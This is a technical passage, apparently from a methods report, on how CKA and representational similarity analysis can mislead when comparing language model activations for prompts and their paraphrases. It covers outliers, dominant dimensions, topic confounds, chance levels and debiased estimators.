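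Adding a fifth prompt with the value 20 in both sets raises the score to 0.975, although the other four prompts are as unrelated as before. Both sets now have a mean of 4, so centring moves the outlier to 16 and the other values to −5 or −3. The outlier's dot product with itself is then 256 in both tables, while the entries among the other prompts lie between 9 and 25. Entries that involve the outlier supply 96% of the numerator.

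The last two rows show the opposite error. The two sets are identical at first, then the fifth paraphrase moves from 0 to 20. CKA falls from 1 to 0.012, although four of the five prompts still match exactly.

When activations have many dimensions, a prompt that lies far from all the others in both sets can raise the CKA score, even if it lies in a different direction in each set.

### Moving part of a set

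Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give an exact result for changes to one set only. They copy a centred set of activations and move some of the copied points by a distance c, all in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / s²) · √P

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, m is their mean activation, and s² is the mean squared length of all the original activations. P is the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If the variance is spread equally over 25 directions, P is 25.

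If the researcher chooses the moved points at random, this limit averages √P / (n − 1), regardless of how many points move. For 100 prompts and a P of 25, the average is about 0.05, so moving either one prompt or fifty can reduce a perfect score to nearly zero.

A single prompt has to move much farther than half the prompts moving together to lower CKA by the same amount. The distances here are in units of s, the typical distance from the mean, and assume that the prompts barely vary in the direction of the move. One prompt out of 100 has to move about 4.5 units to lower CKA to about 0.7, and 9 units to lower it below 0.3. One prompt out of 10,000 has to move about ten times as far. If half the prompts move together, 0.9 and 1.8 units are enough, regardless of the number of prompts. A large sample therefore protects CKA against a rare outlier, but not against a shift that affects a fixed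 share of the prompts.

Such a shift could easily occur in a paraphrase study. An opening such as "Please tell me" does not change CKA if it shifts the activations for every paraphrase equally, but if only half the paraphrases open that way, CKA could fall sharply. A low score may then reflect uneven rewriting, even if the model otherwise treats each question and its paraphrase alike.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data. They sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points inside each cube did not change, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2.

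They repeated the test on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. This time they moved the activations for a whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, yet a single linear classifier could sort both the original and altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one picture also lowered CKA, though they had to be moved much farther.

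In one experiment, they retrained a network to produce CKA values they chose between its layers, while a second training objective kept its outputs close to those of the original network. They did this for linear CKA and for a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that decays with distance.

| Aim of the retraining | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
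|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They could make the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping the network's accuracy at 85.3% or higher. When they plotted the activations of the network with high CKA between all layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This outlier effect emerged during training without anyone specifying it.

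These experiments show that CKA does not always track a network's behaviour, but they do not show how often it fails to do so in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications.

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied large image classifiers, trained in the ordinary way, in which long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another. They traced this pattern, called block structure, to a small group of images with similar backgrounds, whose activation vectors were much longer than the rest. The backgrounds were blue in one network and white in another with the same architecture but a different random start. Removing the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the blocks in all three networks tested, and in one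 of them removing 1% was enough.

### Why large directions count for so much

A dominant dimension can have the same effect as an outlying prompt. Kornblith and colleagues write linear CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each set of activations. Each pair contributes the squared cosine between the two components' patterns across prompts, multiplied by both components' variances. If one component holds nearly all the variance in each set, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between those two components' patterns, and the remaining components have little effect.

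*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this weighting with that of Procrustes measures, which rotate one set to fit the other as closely as possible and score the fit. Both use the singular values of YᵀX, which measure how strongly the two sets vary together along matched directions. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these values, while that of normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, is the sum of the values themselves.

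To see what the squares do, Cloos and colleagues replace one principal component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance and compare the result with the original. If λᵢ is the variance along component i and k is the component replaced, the scores are approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²

normalised Bures similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σ λᵢ

Suppose a set of activations has two components with variances of 9 and 1, and the smaller one carries the meaning of the prompts. Replacing the smaller component with noise removes all the meaning, but CKA between the original and altered activations is still 81/82, or 0.988, so someone who saw only the CKA would have no reason to suspect the loss. Normalised Bures similarity falls to 0.90, and the angular Procrustes score, which rescales the angle to run from 0 to 1, falls to 0.71.

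Cloos and colleagues found a similar failure with recordings from monkeys' brains. They started with random data and adjusted it step by step to maximise its similarity to the recordings. For one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum while the adjusted data still revealed less about the monkeys' task than the recordings did. When they optimised CKA and angular Procrustes similarity together on that dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

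Low-variance components can matter in trained networks too. Davari and colleagues cite *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, in which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found that removing these components barely changed CKA, even when classifiers trained on the activations became significantly less accurate.

If small components are mostly noise, CKA's emphasis on large ones is useful, and a Procrustes measure is more likely to penalise differences that don't matter. In language models, however, the largest components often encode something other than what a paraphrase study is testing. For Godoy Ortiz's multilingual sentences, they mostly encoded the language. If both sets mix languages in the same order, CKA may be high mainly because matching rows are in the same language.

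### Outliers in language models

The risk of outliers depends partly on what the rows represent. Many CKA studies of language models use one row per token instead of one per prompt. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), for example, stacks the activations at every non-padding token position in its texts. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) also uses token positions as rows, and notes that CKA does not by itself identify which features two models share.

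When the two matrices have one row per token, they include the first token of every text unless the researcher excludes it. In models with massive activations at the first token, the first-token rows lie far from all the others at every layer between the one that produces these activations and the one that cancels them. Two such layers can have a CKA near 1 even if they represent all the other tokens quite differently.

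With one row per prompt, the outlier could be a prompt whose final token is a delimiter such as a full stop, when most others end in a question mark. Under mean pooling, the first token's spike adds more to short prompts than to long ones, so prompt length can become the dominant direction in both sets. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found the spike so strong that mean-pooled activations had a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, until the study excluded the first position.

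*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured how much of the variance in activations lies in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activation reached about 8,000. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there, so CKA would depend almost entirely on those components. In Llama 3 8B, the largest values rose gradually to only 30 or 40, and it took hundreds of components to account for the same share of variance. However, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the Llama family, so the result may depend on which tokens a study samples.

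Massive activations may also explain some published patterns. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, computed CKA between the layers of Pythia 6.9B and found a block structure with three groups: the first three layers, the final layer and all the layers in between. Massive activations that appear in an early layer and vanish near the end would produce the same groups. Recomputing the scores without the outlying tokens, as Nguyen and colleagues did with outlying images, would test this explanation.

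*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing Qwen3-1.7B-Base with its intended teacher, the larger Qwen3-4B. The middle layers of the two models reached a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the larger scored 82.9%. This gap in accuracy does not by itself discredit the CKA, since the models could process problems similarly up to the middle layers and differ later.

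The layer-by-layer pattern is less well supported. CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers and varied little between layer pairs, so it barely indicated which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues found that a few massive dimensions dominated these scores. After they masked those dimensions, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, but the match between the models' last layers was still only 0.38.

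### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to leave outliers out. Excluding the first token from every prompt does little harm. Deleting whole prompts is riskier, because the score then describes only the remaining prompts, and a researcher who decides what to delete after seeing the score can influence the result. Fixing a rule in advance, such as excluding any prompt whose activation is more than five times the median length, prevents that influence. The dominant prompts may also be informative, just as the images with blue backgrounds helped show what the network had learned.

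A researcher can find such prompts by recomputing CKA with one prompt left out at a time. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) instead gives each input its own similarity score, which shows variation across the set that an average would not.

Capping large values keeps every prompt but only reduces the problem. If we cap the shared outlier in the five-prompt example at 2, down from 20, CKA falls from 0.975 but is still 0.20, even though the other four prompts are unrelated. The cap is arbitrary, and capping discards the true distance between the outlier and the rest. Scaling every activation to length 1 is a common form of capping and amounts to using a cosine kernel. Nguyen and colleagues found that this kernel was still affected by dominant images, though it produced weaker blocks than the linear kernel.

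An RBF kernel also limits an outlier's influence, by giving two activations at distance d a similarity of exp(−d² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and almost 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers usually set it to a fraction of the median distance between examples. In the five-prompt example, RBF CKA is 0.77 when σ equals the median distance and 0.26 when σ is a fifth of it.

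The narrow bandwidth also held up on the sliding cubes, where wider bandwidths and linear CKA failed. Its drawback is that only very close neighbours affect the result. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, accuracy was 80.6% with a bandwidth of a fifth of the median distance, compared with 99.1% at two fifths.

Changing the kernel also makes results harder to compare between studies. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct versions of CKA in the code of five papers, some of which correct for CKA's tendency to rise when there are few prompts. The versions gave widely different scores for the same two datasets, and no simple conversion made them agree. A CKA value means little unless the paper specifies the kernel, the estimator and any rescaling.

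Ordinal measures discard the sizes of distances and keep only their order. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) propose two in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. For every set of three prompts A, B and C, the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) compares the distance from A to B with the distance from A to C. The score is the share of triplets in which the same distance is shorter in both sets of activations. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) does the same with separate pairs, comparing the distance from A to B with the distance from C to D. If the two sets of activations are independent and ties are rare, both indices average 0.5, whatever the number of prompts or dimensions.

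An outlier can affect only the comparisons that include it. With 100 prompts, one outlier appears in 3% of triplets and 4% of quadruplets, so it can change TSI by at most 0.03 and QSI by at most 0.04, however far away it lies.

Soares and colleagues tested this by moving 2% of the points in a set and comparing it with the original. They used 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and 10,000 activations from an image model. As they moved the points farther, CKA fell to nearly zero in both tests. TSI and QSI stayed close to their guaranteed minimum, which for TSI on the artificial points is about 0.94. Two measures based on shared nearest neighbours also fell sharply. Soares and colleagues attribute this to the use of dot products to find neighbours, which lets one very long activation become a neighbour of many others.

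The ordinal indices are also practical to compute. A random sample of about 18,400 triplets is enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of prompts.

TSI ignores the sizes of distances, so it can miss real changes. Soares and colleagues give an example with two distant pairs of points, where the gap within one pair shrinks from 2 to 1. Every point's neighbours stay in the same order of distance, so TSI stays at 1, while QSI falls to 1/3. In a paraphrase study, TSI could miss a change in how tightly the model groups prompts on one topic compared with another.

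The guarantee also weakens when many prompts change. If half of 100 prompts shift, 88% of triplets include at least one of them, so TSI could in principle change by up to 0.88, and uneven rewriting could still distort the score.

Ordinal measures also do not protect against a dominant dimension, because it can still dominate the distances they rank. Suppose one dimension varies identically in both sets, from −10 to 10, while the other dimensions are unrelated between sets and vary by about 1. Most distances then depend on the shared dimension, so most triplets agree and TSI is high. Soares and colleagues' robustness test does not cover this case, because it moved points without changing the dimensions. Standardising the activations first would reduce the problem.

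## Representational similarity analysis and the choice of prompts

An RSA score depends heavily on the choice of prompts, because one broad difference among them, such as topic, can produce most of the agreement.

### From brain recordings to RDMs

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed the method for neuroscience so that they could test computational models against brain activity without first matching each model unit to a recorded cell or a small region of a brain scan. An early application, described in the review *Representational maps in the brain*, compared human brain scans with single-cell recordings from monkeys. Both species had viewed pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

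For a paraphrase study, RSA takes three steps:

1. Choose a distance and compute it between the activations of every pair of original prompts. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
2. Build a second RDM from the paraphrases, in the same order.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of each RDM, so that each pair appears once, and correlate the two lists. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the distances, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks.

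With squared straight-line distances, RSA and linear CKA start from the same information. If K is the table of dot products used in CKA, the squared distance between prompts i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Subtracting the row and column means from D and adding back the overall mean gives −2 times the centred table that CKA compares. Ordinary RSA subtracts only the overall mean of the entries and leaves out the diagonal, so RSA and CKA scores can differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a comparison across a collection of models in which the two scores correlated at 0.64.

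The weaknesses of the chosen distance carry over to the RDM. A high-variance dimension can dominate both cosine and straight-line distances. A constant offset distorts RSA less than a raw cosine score, because it shrinks all the cosine distances and a common change of scale doesn't affect a correlation. But if only the paraphrases have a large offset, their cosine distances behave like squared straight-line distances, and RSA compares angles in one set with lengths in the other. Offsets don't affect straight-line distances, but outliers do, and the five-prompt example that gave a CKA of 0.975 gives an RSA of 0.99.

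Preprocessing also affects RSA results. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) cite work on brain data in which centring changed the rank order of similarities, which can make clearly different RDMs correlate highly, or the reverse. They also cite a comparison of many distance measures in which the best one varied between studies.

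### Shared topics and mismatched meanings

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 ask at what temperatures water boils and freezes, respectively, while prompts 3 and 4 ask who painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling and when. For simplicity, let each activation be a single number. The activations for prompts 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 10 and 12 in the original wording (set A) and 1, 0, 12 and 10 when paraphrased (set B), so the two prompts on each topic swap values.

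| Pair of prompts | Distance in set A | Distance in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same topic) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 (same topic) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 and 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 and 4 | 11 | 10 |

The RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.91, although the model has confused boiling with freezing and "who" with "when". Linear CKA is also 0.91. The score is high because, in both sets, distances are small within a topic and large between topics. The four between-topic distances alone correlate at −1, since the largest in one set is the smallest in the other.

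Checking one prompt at a time doesn't reveal the swap either. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* describes correlating each picture's distances to the other 91 pictures in humans with the same distances in monkeys. The same check on the four prompts gives correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, because the topics also dominate each prompt's distances.

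Spearman correlation lowers the score to 0.43 here, but it is not a dependable safeguard. If a large set of prompts has two equally common topics, and every within-topic distance is smaller than every between-topic distance in both RDMs, their Spearman correlation is about 0.75 even when they have nothing else in common. With ten equally common topics it is about 0.27, which a reader could easily mistake for a modest but real match in meaning.

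The swap would show up in the direct distances from originals to paraphrases, which RSA discards. Each original is at distance 1 or 2 from its own paraphrase but at distance 0 from the paraphrase of the other question on its topic.

### Similar RDMs from different features

Topic is an obvious explanation for a high score, but unnoticed features of the prompts may also produce one. Dujmović and colleagues describe a "mimic effect", in which two systems have similar RDMs despite responding to different features of the stimuli, because those features happen to vary together. If glossy objects in a set of pictures also tend to be round, a system that registers only gloss and one that registers only shape can have nearly the same RDM.

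In one experiment, Dujmović and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10 and others on copies of the pictures with a single added pixel whose position revealed the class. The pixel-trained networks classified perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they relied on the pixel. For one of these networks, the researchers had chosen the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for networks trained with positions unrelated to those distances, and when the pictures had no pixel.

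In a repeat of the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex, a network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did.

These confounds were artificial because the researchers copied the target RDM when placing the pixels. In a further experiment that partly addresses this objection, they placed pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with faces near other faces and animate things far from inanimate ones. The resulting network matched an RDM from human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many features could follow such a hierarchy by accident. However, Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified a confound behind any published result.

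Prompt sets often have a similar hierarchy. Two questions about water are likely to share vocabulary and style as well as subject matter, and both differ from a question about contract law in all three. The RDMs for the originals and the paraphrases could therefore agree even if the activations for the originals reflect mainly vocabulary and those for the paraphrases mainly subject matter.

Some philosophers would dispute that this is an error. On a holistic view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system, so two systems with the same relations represent the same things. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the relations depend on which stimuli a researcher tests. In their example, two different mathematical functions produce highly correlated RDMs for birds and bicycles but weakly correlated ones for dogs and aeroplanes. Even a holist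 would therefore need to show that the match extends beyond one prompt set.

The stimuli can make representations look similar even without learning. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two noisy copies of an image classifier by adding random noise to every parameter, then compared the copies' first layers. Their CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version trained further on similar pictures. Pictures that are alike as inputs tend to stay alike in early layers, whatever a network has learned. Early layers of a language model could likewise give similar RDMs for originals and paraphrases because the prompts on each topic share words.

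### Easy features and irrelevant differences

A model can compute two features equally well even though one accounts for far more of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this with small networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

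The networks learned both features perfectly, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variance in the layer before the output. Keeping only the two largest principal components preserved the easy feature completely but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. The hard feature still affected the networks' output, since changing the activations along its direction flipped their answers about it. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference in variance but did not eliminate it.

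Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums appeared less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. The result was much the same with straight-line and cosine distances.

In transformers trained to classify English sentences, the identity of a noun in a given role accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. If ordinary language models behave similarly, nouns such as "water" may largely determine an RDM, while a negation or the difference between boiling and freezing barely affects it. This is a conjecture, because the models tested were small and trained on classification. The bias towards easy features also reversed in some image networks and for some combinations of training settings.

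RSA can also show differences that don't matter. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are evenly spaced, but the whole arrangement can be rotated to any angle. A readout rotated with the arrangement always recovers the direction perfectly, but the similarity between the activations for two directions a quarter-turn apart ranges from 0 to 0.5, depending on the arrangement's angle.

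They found the same effect in 1,000 networks trained to compress and reconstruct rotated images of one handwritten character. The similarity between two fixed rotations had a correlation of 0.76 with the size of the network's angle, while reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.03 with it. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The effect shrinks when neurons cover the circle densely, but training sometimes left only four effective neurons out of 15.

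This result matters more for comparisons between models than for paraphrases in one model, where the arrangement is fixed and no change in wording is obviously equivalent to a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* makes the related point that when networks perform the same function, the part of their activations that is irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA and make the networks look arbitrarily different. Exact results for deep linear networks also show that similarity in representation need not match similarity in function.

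### How far a score carries over to other prompts

The best large-scale evidence on changing the stimuli comes from vision. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) computed the similarity between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They mainly used linear CKA, but its average scores correlated highly with those from RSA. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the model pairs that scored high on one also scored high on the other.

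The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs was therefore fairly consistent across datasets, but the scores could change considerably, especially in the middle of the range. Results on medical images and pictures of aircraft agreed least with those on the other datasets.

The relation between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar activations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied pictures, many pairs of models were accurate despite having dissimilar activations.

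This report has no comparable figure for paraphrases in language models, and 0.756 should not be used in its place. But the study is a good reason to repeat an RSA on several independently written prompt sets. A score from 100 factual questions may not hold for instructions or arguments.

### Why ordinary p-values mislead

Testing more prompts from the same source makes a score more precise, but by less than one would expect from the number of RDM entries. An RDM for 100 prompts has 4,950 distinct entries, all computed from the same 100 activations. Each prompt appears in 99 of them, so one unusual activation changes 99 entries. The standard p-value for a correlation is calculated as if the entries were independent, so any correlation above about 0.03 would count as significant at the 5% level.

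Suppose two sets of activations are unrelated, each activation is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and the RDMs use squared distances. For 100 prompts, the RSA score then has a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the standard formula gives 0.014. A score of 0.05 would therefore get a p-value below 0.001, although chance alone often produces scores that large.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested RDMs with randomisation and bootstrap techniques. A valid test shuffles or resamples whole prompts, so that all the distances involving a prompt move together. Shuffling individual entries would wrongly treat those distances as independent. Confidence intervals also require resampling whole prompts.

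Cui and colleagues recognised that pairs sharing an item might have correlated errors, but reported that a Durbin-Watson test supported treating their regression errors as independent. That test compares only neighbouring errors in a list, so it provides limited evidence of independence in a table where each item affects entries throughout.

### Separating topic, wording and meaning

Resampling prompts gives a valid measure of uncertainty but cannot remove a confound, which requires a prompt set that separates the possible explanations. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the ripe apples are all red and the unripe ones green, activity that represents colour will appear to represent ripeness. Using a variety that can be ripe while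 green separates the two.

The equivalent for prompts is to combine each meaning with each wording:

| | Boiling | Freezing |
|---|---|---|
| "At what temperature" form | At what temperature does water boil? | At what temperature does water freeze? |
| "Point" form | What is the boiling point of water? | What is the freezing point of water? |

Prompts in the same column share a meaning, and prompts in the same row share a sentence form. Repeating the design for other topics lets topic vary as well. A researcher can then compute one RDM for all the prompts and build three reference RDMs, for topic, wording and meaning, each with 0 for pairs that match in that respect and 1 for pairs that differ. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which each reference RDM expresses a definite hypothesis.

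Partial correlation measures how well two tables agree after removing what a third table can explain. In the swap example, controlling for the topic table changes the correlation between the two RDMs from 0.91 to −0.82. The small distances within topics no longer inflate the score, so it now reflects the mismatch.

Comparing only prompts on the same topic is more direct, but it needs at least three prompts per topic and preferably many more. Two prompts give only one within-topic distance, and swapping the prompts doesn't change it. Within-topic distances are also smaller, so noise affects them more, and a low correlation may reflect noisy measurements as well as mismatched meanings.

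Cui and colleagues correct for similarity between the inputs in a similar way. They fit a regression that predicts each table from the input similarities, subtract the prediction, and compare what remains. In the first-layer example, this lowered the CKA of the randomised networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the related networks from 0.95 to 0.72, so the related networks now scored higher, as expected.

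The correction helped RSA only in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether RSA scored 50 pairs of related networks as more similar than random networks. In the second of eight blocks of layers, corrected RSA identified all 50 pairs, while ordinary RSA identified either none or 28%, depending on how they randomised the networks. In the fourth block, neither version identified any.

For prompts, the input table could record shared words or distances between the token vectors that enter the first layer. This correction removes only the confounds the researcher measured, and only to the extent that the regression captures their effect. If every paraphrase shares most of its words with its original, the correction may remove agreement in meaning along with agreement in wording.

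### Where RSA is the right tool

RSA is most useful when direct comparison is impossible, such as between models with different numbers of dimensions or between activations and behaviour. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) also describes using it to compare stages of processing within one model, where the dimensions may play different roles at each stage.

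*From Associations to Activations* compares eight language models' activations for 5,000 nouns with the same models' word choices. In a forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, enough to pair it with every other noun once. In a free-association task, the model produced five words of its own, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses.

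The researchers centred the activations, computed cosine similarities and correlated them with the behavioural similarities. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Two baselines make the 0.43 easier to interpret. Similarities from FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors, gave 0.20, and average similarities from the other models' activations gave 0.74.

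The researchers also repeated the analysis within 21 broad categories, such as animals and feelings. Forced choice matched the activations better than free association did in 20 of them, so its advantage does not come only from separating broad categories. The prompt still affected the forced-choice correlation, which was 0.46 when the noun appeared in a task instruction and 0.35 when the researchers averaged its activations over 50 ordinary sentences. The correlation was also higher for common nouns than for rare ones.

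In a regression tested on held-out nouns, word vectors and the other models' activations explained 56.9% of the variance in a model's own similarities, and adding the model's behaviour raised this only to 58.7%. Most of the structure the regression could predict was therefore common to many models. The paper describes its analyses as correlational and suggests testing whether changing or removing activations changes the model's word choices as predicted.

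## What score unrelated activations would get

Two unrelated sets of activations rarely have a linear CKA of 0, and they can score above 0.9 when there are far fewer prompts than dimensions. A high score therefore means little unless the researcher knows what unrelated activations would score under the same conditions.

### Why random matrices appear similar

Suppose X and Y each hold activations for n prompts in p dimensions, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA compares their tables of dot products, K for X and L for Y. Each diagonal entry in these tables is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 and its square averages p.

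In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal products are about p² each, while the off-diagonal products mostly cancel, which leaves np². The squared size of each table is np² from the diagonal plus about n²p from everything else. Ignoring the small effect of centring,

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.95. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 78,000 prompts.

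The inflation also hides real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that with a fixed number of prompts, linear CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, even when the two sets share only a weak signal. Suppose half the variance in each set comes from a common signal and the other half is independent noise. With unlimited prompts, CKA would be 0.25. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.965, barely above the 0.953 for unrelated sets.

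Real activations are inflated less, because their variance lies in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the chance level. Averaged over every way of pairing the prompts in one set with those in the other, linear CKA is

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1)

where P_X and P_Y are the participation ratios (effective numbers of directions) of the two sets. For the random matrices above, the participation ratio is about 190, close to its maximum of 199, because the variance is spread almost evenly. At a participation ratio of 25, the chance level for 200 prompts falls to 0.13. If one direction holds 90% of the variance, as can happen in models with massive activations, the chance level is below 0.01, though that direction can still produce a high CKA by itself.

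By this formula, the score for unrelated activations can also differ between layers of one model. If the participation ratio is 10 at an early layer and 100 at a later one, unrelated activations for 200 prompts would score 0.05 at the early layer and 0.50 at the later one. A rise in raw CKA between originals and paraphrases could therefore reflect only variance spreading across more dimensions. RSA largely avoids this problem because it leaves out the diagonal, and Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level stayed near 0 at every width they tested.

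### Leaving out each prompt's similarity with itself

Debiased CKA removes the inflation at its source by setting the diagonal of both tables to 0. Take the dot products before centring, delete the diagonals, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of row i in the two tables and k and l the sums of all their entries. The estimator is

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + k·l / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

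The second and third terms centre the matrices, with a correction for the missing diagonal. Debiased CKA is HSICᵤ(K, L) divided by the square root of HSICᵤ(K, K) · HSICᵤ(L, L). Shi and colleagues prove that it averages exactly 0 over all pairings, with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), or about 0.007 for 200 prompts. Unrelated sets can therefore score slightly below 0. In the example with the half-shared signal, debiased CKA would be close to the true value of 0.25.

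*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) uses standard and debiased CKA to compare a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that have between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to an approximation cited in the paper, standard CKA is about 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout.

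They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures. The recordings were functional MRI scans for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854. They ran each comparison with the recordings in the correct order, with the pictures shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

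Standard CKA was high for random numbers. For MEG it was the same whether or not the pictures were shuffled, and for MRI scans it was only slightly higher when the order was correct. Debiased CKA was 0 for random and shuffled data and positive only for correctly ordered MRI scans. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas match early layers of a classifier and later areas match later layers.

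Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure found in all brain recordings. A simpler explanation is that the chance level depends on the participation ratio, which measures how evenly a recording's variance is spread across dimensions. Shuffling the pictures does not change that spread, so the chance level remains. The variance of random numbers is spread more evenly, so they score higher still.

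Debiasing corrects for a limited number of prompts, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low on average when a researcher observes only some of the neurons. If each set has a true participation ratio of γ and the researcher samples Q neurons from each, the score is approximately the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned sets would score only 0.40.

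This is a serious problem in neuroscience, where electrodes reach few of the neurons in a region. A language model's activations are fully observable, so the problem arises only if someone keeps a subset of dimensions, for instance to save memory. Even then, the score may drop only slightly. With 1,000 dimensions and a γ of 25, the formula gives 0.98 for perfectly aligned sets. But the formula assumes that the two sets use different neurons with equal variance. A paraphrase study would keep the same dimensions for both sets, and if there were a rogue dimension, the result would depend heavily on whether the sample included it.

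### Shuffling which prompts are paired

A permutation null estimates the chance level from the data and works for any score, including those with no debiased version. It takes five steps:

1. Compute the score with every original matched to its own paraphrase.
2. Shuffle the rows of the paraphrase matrix, so that originals are matched with paraphrases at random.
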